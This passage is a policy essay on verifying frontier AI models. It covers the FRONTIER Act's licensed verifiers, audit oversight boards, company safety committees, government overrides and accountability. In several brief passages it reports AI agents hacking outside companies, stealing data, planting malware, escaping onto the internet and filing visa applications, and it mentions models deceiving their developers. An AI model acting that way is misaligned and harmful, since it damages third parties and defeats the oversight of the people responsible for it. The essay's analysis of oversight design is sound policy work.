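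The developer also does not have to wait for a verifier before releasing a model, so it could release one in February and receive the next regular report in July. In the Accounting Today opinion piece *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

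The Act is stronger on access because it would require developers to give their verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems whenever the verifiers reasonably needed them. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR in 2026, but under the Act an unjustified refusal could cost a developer $1 million a day.

If the Act became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Developers would then have at least a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If the first licence came six months after the rules, no developer would need a verifier before the end of 2028. If no suitable applicant ever got a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

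The office in charge might also be weak. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave the licensing job to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The July text creates a new post without setting a budget for licensing. It charges large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. According to the post on the implementing office, the result is likely to be "unprepared" and "underpowered". Supervising a few verifiers would take far fewer people than testing every model, but those people would still need to be able to recognise a bad test.

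### The state proposals and Anthropic's draft bill

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. Later state proposals made verification voluntary. A state would choose the outcomes it wanted, license private verifiers and let them work out the technical criteria. A developer that passed would receive a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits.

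A voluntary scheme is easier for companies to accept, but the developers that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer. Legal protection would attract more of them, but a company could then pay a private body for verification that helps defeat its victims' claims. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no such protection.

Other parts of the federal bill also come from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the earlier draft's rules on safety frameworks and public reports closely track state laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the bill's outside checks to an Illinois bill, SB 315, which stood out mainly for requiring independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own auditing obligations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to that and to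 the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Any member of the public, including an engineer, could confidentially report a safety incident under the Act, but the July text doesn't specifically protect an engineer from being fired for it.

Anthropic's proposals changed during 2026. In June, Dario Amodei wrote that government should be able to block a model "in light of third-party assessment", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Anthropic's policy framework, published that month, also said that Congress should override state law only narrowly (Anthropic, 2026). In October, a confidential draft bill from the company leaked. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called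 the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

A government that licenses evaluators can revoke the licence of one that passed a dangerous model, which could otherwise keep working for any developer willing to hire it. There is still a reasonable argument for doing without licences. A small research group might be excellent at finding flaws in models but unable to spend months on paperwork, and a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. The FRONTIER Act itself lets unlicensed auditors do the yearly compliance audit. A quick provisional licence for small groups would keep most of the benefit of having no licences, and the government could still revoke it.

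### A board for the auditors

Verifiers also need supervision. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, the environment and health on five features: what the auditor examines, how independent it is, what access and protection it has, what professional standards it must meet, and what happens after the audit. They warn that vague audits can become "cheap talk", as some certificates of companies' social and environmental conduct have.

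Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board for AI that would set the scope of audits, write rules on auditors' independence and discipline auditors that broke them. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other services to it, and could have lost both by auditing honestly. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects a sample of their audits and can fine or ban firms that fall short. It does not audit the companies itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both the PCAOB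 and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

Inspection is probably the most useful part to copy. An AI audit board could choose one of a verifier's past assessments, read the working papers and rerun some of the tests. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers and developers to keep supporting materials for five years. It should specify that these include the version of the model the verifier examined, because inspectors might otherwise be unable to repeat the tests.

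An audit board could also impose penalties short of revoking a verifier's licence, such as fining the firm, barring the person who signed the report or ordering a second assessment at the firm's expense. The Act forbids verifiers from knowingly making false statements but sets no fine for doing so, and its main sanction is loss of the licence. If there were only three licensed verifiers, revoking one licence could leave a third of the work undone, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to do it.

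The Act protects a licensed verifier from claims over a catastrophe, even if it was negligent, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The usual reason is that a firm earning $20 million a year could not pay a billion-dollar claim and might refuse the work. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes some protection while the government also examines the same developers itself, and less once the public relies mainly on the verifiers. That seems better, because it encourages new firms to enter without permanently excusing negligence.

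### The company picks and pays its judge

Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB did not remove auditing's central conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act would leave the same conflict in verification. A very large developer would "retain" a licensed verifier, and the July text does not limit how often the developer could switch.

Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay it $20 million a year. Losing one would cost it a quarter of its revenue. The verifier's managers would know this even if no client threatened to leave. They might therefore give a client the benefit of the doubt on a close question, and every question about catastrophic risk is likely to involve some doubt.

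The Act would bar a developer from making the fee for its yearly compliance audit depend on the result. It would also require the Under Secretary to write rules for licensed verifiers on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of money. But a verifier on a fixed fee is still under pressure if it expects an unfavourable result to lose it next year's contract. It would help to require a developer to explain publicly why it dropped a verifier, and to let the verifier reply. Listed companies and their auditors in the United States already do this.

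Hired experts can also lose control of what the public learns about their findings. Raji and colleagues cite the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. A consultancy did an audit for the company, which controlled how the findings were released, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed. The FRONTIER Act handles this problem better than it handles the hiring of experts, because the government would get the full report directly.

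### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who picks and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different system.

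The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- A separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

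Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The better reports led to these cuts partly because the regulator could punish the worst offenders.

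The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the first three started together. A government that copied random assignment but left out the repeat measurements might get a much smaller improvement.

### A market with very few buyers and sellers

Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy. Developers could pay fees into a regulator-run fund, as ARI proposes, and the fund could pay the verifiers. A developer could then not delay a verifier's payment or offer a higher fee, but it could still reward a lenient verifier with more work if it chose its own verifiers.

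Random assignment would remove the reward for leniency. If one of three licensed verifiers is lenient, developers that can choose will tend to pick it, whereas random assignment would give it only a third of the work. But an expert in biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks, so the regulator would have to assign verifiers separately for each kind of risk. After excluding those with a conflict of interest, it might have only one candidate left.

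ARI suggests introducing licensed verifiers gradually. At first the government would examine every developer itself, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Later each developer would also choose one licensed verifier for each type of risk. In the last phase the government would assign a second verifier in place of most of its own examinations. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate.

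The two-verifier rule is useful even if it doubles the cost. A lenient verifier would know that another verifier, which it did not choose, was examining the same company and might expose its leniency. The rule also gives a small market something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, because a second team could rerun a tenth of the tests on the same version of a model. Comparing the scores would be fairly easy, but two honest teams might still disagree about how likely the model was to cause a disaster. Paying verifiers for accuracy would therefore work for test scores but not for most of the judgments that matter.

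ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. With so few developers, this limit conflicts with the goal of having verifiers compete. If five developers each hired two verifiers, there would be ten contracts. Under a 25% limit, each verifier would need at least four clients of equal size, so the ten contracts could support only two verifiers. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market. Verifiers could also earn money elsewhere, perhaps by testing AI systems for hospitals and banks.

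Gujarat's inspectors had another advantage, because they could measure a plant's smoke again the same week. Nobody can quickly check whether a verifier was right that a catastrophe was unlikely. If it approves a model with a 2% yearly chance of causing one, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe and the verifier will seem to have done a good job. The Act's threat to revoke the licences of verifiers that approve unacceptably risky models is therefore weak unless the supervisor investigates before a disaster.

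Supervisors could get quicker feedback by giving each verifier a model with flaws that the supervisor knows about but the verifier does not, and counting how many it found. A verifier that found two out of ten would need to improve before it assessed a real product. This test would not reveal unknown dangers, but it would be much more informative than waiting for a catastrophe.

### Would competing verifiers learn faster than one agency?

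Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write a test into law, and that a single agency would update its rules slowly. They say competing verifiers could try different methods, pay higher salaries than the government and adopt a better test as soon as one of them invented it. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard but lets verifiers improve their own methods.

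Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that the market would build expertise outside the AI companies. They say METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary skill. Insurers could also use the verifiers' findings to price a model's risk, which they find difficult today. Freedman runs Fathom, so the article is partly advocacy.

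Their main example is a set of incidents that Anthropic disclosed after the break-in at Hugging Face. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies. The models stole data from one and planted malware in another. Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found out only months later, when it reviewed its records. A verifier with access to the same records might have found the break-ins earlier, if it had thought to look.

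Some evidence suggests that outsiders catch what an official tester misses. Raji and colleagues write that NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring how its accuracy varied between demographic groups. After an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The Gender Shades auditors did not depend on the companies they tested for future contracts, so the example supports independent testing more than it supports a market in which developers choose their testers.

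Competition makes verifiers better only if customers want better verification. A developer that is required to hire a verifier may prefer a cheap, quick and friendly assessment. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a much stronger reason to want a strict one. Assigning verifiers at random would stop them from competing on leniency. A regulator could then give more work to those that found the most genuine flaws, which would preserve the incentive to improve that supporters expect from competition.

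Competition among verifiers also requires working assessment methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal AI law, warns that the blueprint's audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. Several verifiers might develop those methods faster than one agency, but they could also spend years selling assessments based on weak methods. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly government report on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence, which could reveal a failing market fairly early.

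A verifier that invents a better test also has a commercial reason to keep it secret, so other verifiers may go on missing dangers the test would catch. An agency that developed such a test could share it with all its examiners immediately. A licensing rule could require verifiers to report serious new dangers to one another immediately and share new testing methods within a year, which would still give the inventor a head start.

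## Boards and governments: who has the last word

A company's oversight board and a government can both claim a role in overseeing the same model, and the law rarely settles in advance which has the final say. A board can relate to a government in four ways, and several may apply at once.

| What the government does | What the board's decision is worth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires the company to have a board | Depends on the powers the law gives it | US law makes listed companies keep an audit committee of independent directors |
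| Relies on the board's findings | Evidence that can shorten the government's own checks | A regulator examines a model less closely because a board has already done so |
| Reviews the board's decisions | A first ruling that the government can overturn | The Securities and Exchange Commission hears appeals from FINRA |
| Decides over the board's head | Nothing, unless officials choose to ask | The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 |

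A government that requires a company to have an oversight board also has to define who may serve on it, or the company could appoint friends of its chief executive. US securities law sets such rules for audit committees, whose members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it.

Relying on a board's approval makes sense for a regulator only if the board sometimes refuses. Suppose one new model in ten is unsafe, and a careful board approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. A model it approves has about a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, so a regulator with few staff could reasonably check other models first. If the board approves everything, the chance is still 10%, and the regulator learns nothing from its approval. The regulator therefore needs to see the board's refusals as well as its approvals.

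### The White House accord

The US government's clearest request for oversight boards is in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI), which President Donald Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* lists both among the companies that joined the voluntary commitments the Biden White House announced in 2023.

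Each company made four commitments, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in order:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
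2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors. The staff who run the controls report to it, as do the auditors inside and outside the company, and it ensures that the company fixes what they find.

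The committee's direct line to the people who run the controls may be its most valuable feature. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that heard directly from worried staff could have acted on such warnings. It would be much less useful if the reports had to pass through the same executives first.

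The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law, and promised to carry them out either way. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg used similar words, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as finished work.

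Much of the accord was not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already followed several of the practices, and that existing controls had not stopped OpenAI's model from getting onto the internet and breaching Hugging Face. The board committee was probably the biggest formal change, because few developers' safety policies had given directors a clear role in overseeing risk.

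### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On December 3, the companies met officials from Trump's AI task force and agreed on five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
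| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The board committees have the least firm deadline. The White House wrote that each company "will aim" to hold the meeting by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

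The dates also fall in an awkward order. A company that hired its auditor on December 31 would give it a month before the committee met, while METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the first committee meetings will probably discuss the plan for an audit rather than its results. A committee that met in mid-January might find that the company had not yet written the standards it was supposed to meet. A second meeting in the spring would be more informative, but no date has been set for one.

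### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define what makes a committee independent. OpenAI could presumably use its Safety and Security Committee, although most of the committee's members also sit on the board of the company they review. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so even a director with no other tie to the company keeps the seat only as long as Zuckerberg wants. It is also unclear whether a director who runs one of the developer's large customers would count as independent. The companies could settle most of these questions by adopting the rules for audit committees and adding a ban on members from major customers and suppliers.

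The accord does not specify who chooses the external auditor either, so the committee, rather than management, could choose one without amending the accord.

The commitments also don't include publishing anything. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but the public may never learn who sits on a committee or what an auditor found. Each company could at least publish the names of its auditor and committee members, the date of the last audit and the number of serious problems still unresolved. A sentence such as "the auditor found ten serious problems and four remain" would not reveal any trade secrets.

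The accord's largest gap is what happens after a bad report. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord gives it no power to pause a model and no duty to tell anyone outside. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's monitors miss a fifth of its AI agents, and management promises a repair by September. The committee could accept the promise, the agents could keep running all summer, and the company would arguably have kept to the accord.

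The government could still act against a company that ignored its commitments. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head the new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, even though nobody can enforce the accord itself.

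*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), a vice chair was to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120 days to settle the government's approach end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the committees' first reviews are due. If the companies shared those reviews, the task force would have some evidence on whether voluntary oversight was working. The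 task force did not discuss any new laws at its October meeting.

### California's law and its first year

Unlike a voluntary accord, a statute can impose penalties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not require an oversight board, but a company must describe how its internal governance will ensure that it follows its framework. A company that includes a board in that description and then ignores it could be breaking the law, so SB 53 gives some legal force to boards that companies set up voluntarily.

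*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise. It also requires them to disclose evidence and gives the state the power to check it. This evidence is supposed to inform stricter laws later.

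California's AI safety law, SB 53, missed the most important evidence of its first year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that harms only computers does not meet that test. The law also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, but that is harder to establish. Near misses are often the best warning of a disaster, so leaving them out is a serious failing in a law meant to gather evidence. A board should require management to report far more than the law does.

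Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed strange network traffic might not qualify, and boards depend on such people to learn what management has missed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

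Newsom has since moved towards much stricter rules. On November 18, 2026, his administration published new recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

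These are recommendations, and most would presumably need new legislation. If they became law, California could overrule a company board that had approved a model. A board could still help by checking in advance that the company's shutdown procedure works, because an emergency order achieves little if nobody knows how many copies of a model are running, or if switching it off also disables a hospital's software.

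Newsom has already signed one law that sets up a framework for private bodies to verify AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Both could help boards find qualified outsiders, but neither requires companies to listen to them.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and puts an office within the state's financial regulator in charge of supervision. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a conservative think tank, concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument seems right for test methods, which go out of date quickly, but it is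 weaker against requiring independent directors or protecting whistleblowers, since those rules would not need rewriting for each new model.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger powers behind it. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
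- assess and reduce severe risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to withdraw it from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, despite its name, is a group of member state representatives who advise on applying the law. It does not oversee individual companies.

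The Act does not require a company to have an oversight board, but the Commission's code of practice comes close. Signing the code is optional. It helps developers show that they comply with the Act, though they can try to show this in other ways. Developers that sign must make someone responsible for overseeing how the company manages severe risks, and a committee of directors or an independent council can fill that role. Europe thus asks signatories for something like the accord's fourth commitment and has a regulator that can examine the results.

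### When a board says stop and the government wants the model

Suppose a board halts a model because it does not reliably obey its operators in tests, but the Defense Department wants to use it to look for flaws in an adversary's networks. The board's ruling binds the company but not the government. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can order companies to give priority to government contracts. It is much less clear whether the Act could force a developer to hand over a model that it considers unfinished and does not sell, and the courts might take months to decide.

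The US government has already threatened to use this law against an AI company. In February 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models. Amodei refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and said in a public statement that the department had threatened to invoke the Act. That dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and the refusal came from Anthropic's management. A board that halted a release would probably face the same threats and the possible loss of other government contracts.

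There is a decent case for giving the government the last word. Voters can remove a president but have no such power over a company's board. Officials may also know from intelligence reports that a hostile state is about to deploy a similar system, in which case waiting carries a risk that the board cannot see.

On the other hand, the government in this example is a customer in a hurry, which makes it a poor judge of the model's safety. If the model escaped its operators' control, the damage might spread beyond the Defense Department. The government's secrecy would also make it hard to discover later that the board had been right.

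A reasonable compromise would let the government override a board only for its own use of a model, and only through a written order from a named official. The board would attach its objections, and the relevant committees of Congress would receive both. This would prevent officials from overriding the board through a private phone call to the chief executive, and it would make clear who was responsible if the model caused harm, though it would not stop a determined president.

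A company could also avoid the conflict by never telling its board. If the board's rules cover only a "release", managers might argue that handing a model to one agency for secret work does not count. A board's mandate should therefore cover any transfer of a model outside the company, and at least one board member and one of the board's staff should have a security clearance.

### When a board approves and the government blocks

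The government prevailed in June 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety 17 months earlier, on his first day back in office.

Ten days after the new order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. They returned on July 1, according to an October Lawfare analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system. Anthropic had judged the models fit for use, and the government overruled it. Formal approval from an oversight board would have made no legal difference, since a private body cannot exempt a company from export controls.

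The government had some reason to worry. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the executive order to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. Security agencies may understand such a threat better than a company's directors do, and they do not lose revenue when a model is unavailable. If a board makes a mistake, someone needs the power to correct it quickly.

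But export controls are a poor tool for judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough for everyone, because they are designed to decide what may go to foreigners. Federal law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company has little chance of proving an official wrong. Anthropic had especially bad relations with the administration's supporters, and Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to them. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out that politics influenced the decision, though the bad relations do not prove that it did.

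The review system that followed has the same weakness. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order but declined to publish it, so a board cannot tell whether its own threshold is stricter or looser than the government's. It might approve a model in good faith, and the government might then block that model under a rule the board had never seen.

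Publishing the general criteria would help, even if the government kept its particular tests secret. Officials who block a model could also give the company's board their reasons in confidence and set a date for reconsidering the decision. The board would then know what had to change and could apply the lesson to the next model.

A board can make a government block shorter, or perhaps unnecessary, by keeping a good record. If the board has written down which tests it saw, which objections it heard and why it approved the model, officials can use that record to look for the mistake. They should not rely on it completely, for the same reason that they should not rely on a board that never refuses. When the government lifts a block, the board should decide for itself whether to release the model again, because officials worried about hacking may not have examined anything else.

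### Different national rules and calls for an international body

A company that sells one model around the world may have to satisfy several governments. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall into Europe's strictest category but below California's threshold of 10^26. The company could adopt the strictest rule everywhere, but then one government would in effect decide for people who could not vote for it. Or it could keep the model out of the stricter market, which would leave its board with two standards for the same product.

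Rules can also contradict each other. If the AI Office in Brussels asked to test a model while American export controls barred the company from sending it abroad, the company could not obey both. Its board could not resolve the conflict, but it could warn management before the company announced a release date.

The United States has a smaller version of the same problem among its states. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism" in June 2026, under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would give companies a single set of rules, but it could freeze SB 53's narrow definition of an incident in federal law just as California was trying to improve it.

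Several people, including Sam Altman, have called for an international body instead. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, October 2026) covered the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is more drastic. It would have countries prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence under present conditions, and it takes nuclear arms control agreements as its precedents.

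These proposals would give company boards different jobs. An international standards body could set thresholds for boards to apply, and its inspectors could check some of the boards' decisions. If a treaty banned the most advanced training altogether, a board could only check that its company was obeying the ban and help inspectors if it was not.

A ban would also have serious drawbacks. Countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose much of its lead, and inspectors might leak or steal what they learned. An agreement strong enough to stop every secret project could also help authoritarian governments control their citizens. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would probably end much worse, so the case for a ban depends mainly on how likely one thinks that outcome is.

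Treaties can be slow to negotiate, which is a problem however serious one thinks the risk is. According to the notes on the draft treaty, the START agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Talks that began in early 2027 and took as long would finish in 2036, and AI companies will release many models before then. Governments can negotiate faster when they are frightened enough.

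A much smaller agreement could come sooner. Governments could promise to tell one another within two days when they block a model, and to name at least the type of danger. A regulator in London or Seoul could then decide whether its country's hospitals and banks should keep using the model, and other developers' boards could check whether their companies' models had the same flaw.

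## Accountability: who oversees the board

An oversight board can make bad decisions too. Its members might approve a dangerous model because they trust the chief executive, or hold up a useful medical model for a year because none of them wants the blame for an accident. Protecting members from the company doesn't prevent either mistake and can make both harder to correct.

### What accountability requires

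Accountability, as Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body that can question and judge that conduct. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional association. Whoever is accountable may face consequences, either formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman usually cannot punish a government agency but can expose its failings to a parliament that has more power over it.

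The definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. Publishing a report is transparency, which helps a forum but does not replace one. Asking the public for its views before making a decision is consultation. Giving orders is control, and the person who receives them may never have to explain anything.

By this standard, existing boards are only partly accountable. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, so an outsider can question them, but it is unclear what would happen if they answered badly. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons, but a user who thinks a ruling is foolish cannot make the members defend it. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. The founders and employees acting together can apparently overrule the trustees, but they are among the people the trustees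 are supposed to check.

A board can also make the company less accountable. After an accident, managers can point out that the board approved the model, and the board can reply that the managers' briefing was wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Whoever holds the company to account can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks equal blame is fair only in special cases, such as small bodies that decide together. A five-member board fits that description, but a member who voted against the model should not lose their seat because of the accident, so the board needs to record its votes.

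### Correction and pressure

A board's independence and accountability conflict, because any means of correcting the board can also be used to pressure it. The power to remove careless members or cut a lazy board's budget can also be used to threaten careful members or punish a strict board. *The fish's head*, a paper on anti-corruption agencies, warns that outsiders who want to interfere with an agency are likely to target its top officials. The rules for appointing and removing those officials therefore affect how impartial the agency is.

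The conflict is less severe if someone other than the company corrects the board. A board can answer to a court and still be free to decide against the company. Some pressure remains, since politicians and regulators have their own aims and companies lobby them, but those with the power to punish the board don't profit directly from the next release.

It also helps to require two separate bodies to agree before a member is removed. Suppose each body would vote to remove a bad member 80% of the time and a good but inconvenient one 20% of the time, independently of the other. A bad member is then four times as likely to be removed as a good one if one body decides alone. Requiring both to agree lowers the chances of removal to 64% and 4%, which makes the bad member 16 times as likely to be removed, but it also means that a bad member stays 36% of the time.

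### The regress argument

If a board needs an overseer, the overseer may need one as well. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel lecture in economics, traces the worry to the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband could not trust the guards he set over his wife. Plato had been more optimistic, and a character in the *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

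1. Anyone with power over dangerous AI models may misuse it or make mistakes, and so needs an overseer.
2. A board that can approve or stop a release has such power.
3. The board therefore needs an overseer.
4. An overseer that can correct the board also has such power, so it needs an overseer too.
5. The same applies to every further overseer, and the number of people is finite.
6. Either someone at the top has no overseer, or the oversight runs in a circle.

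Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, proved that if every member of a finite organisation has a reviewer, the reviews must form a circle somewhere. Because everyone has a reviewer, the chain from any member to their reviewer, then to the reviewer's reviewer, and so on, never ends. In an organisation of 50 people, it must therefore return to someone already on it by the 50th step.

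If two boards review only each other, each has a reviewer, but they can agree to be lenient and nobody will stop them. Bendor and Swistak prove that if groups need reviewers as well as individuals, a chain of reviews must lead from any person in the system to any other. Elections help to create such chains, because voters judge politicians, who oversee the officials who apply the law to voters.

The body that oversees a board needs less checking than the board itself if its powers are narrower. A panel that can only remove members for taking bribes, for example, can do far less harm than a board that can release a model. Each further layer can have narrower powers and need less supervision, so a society can reasonably stop after a few layers.

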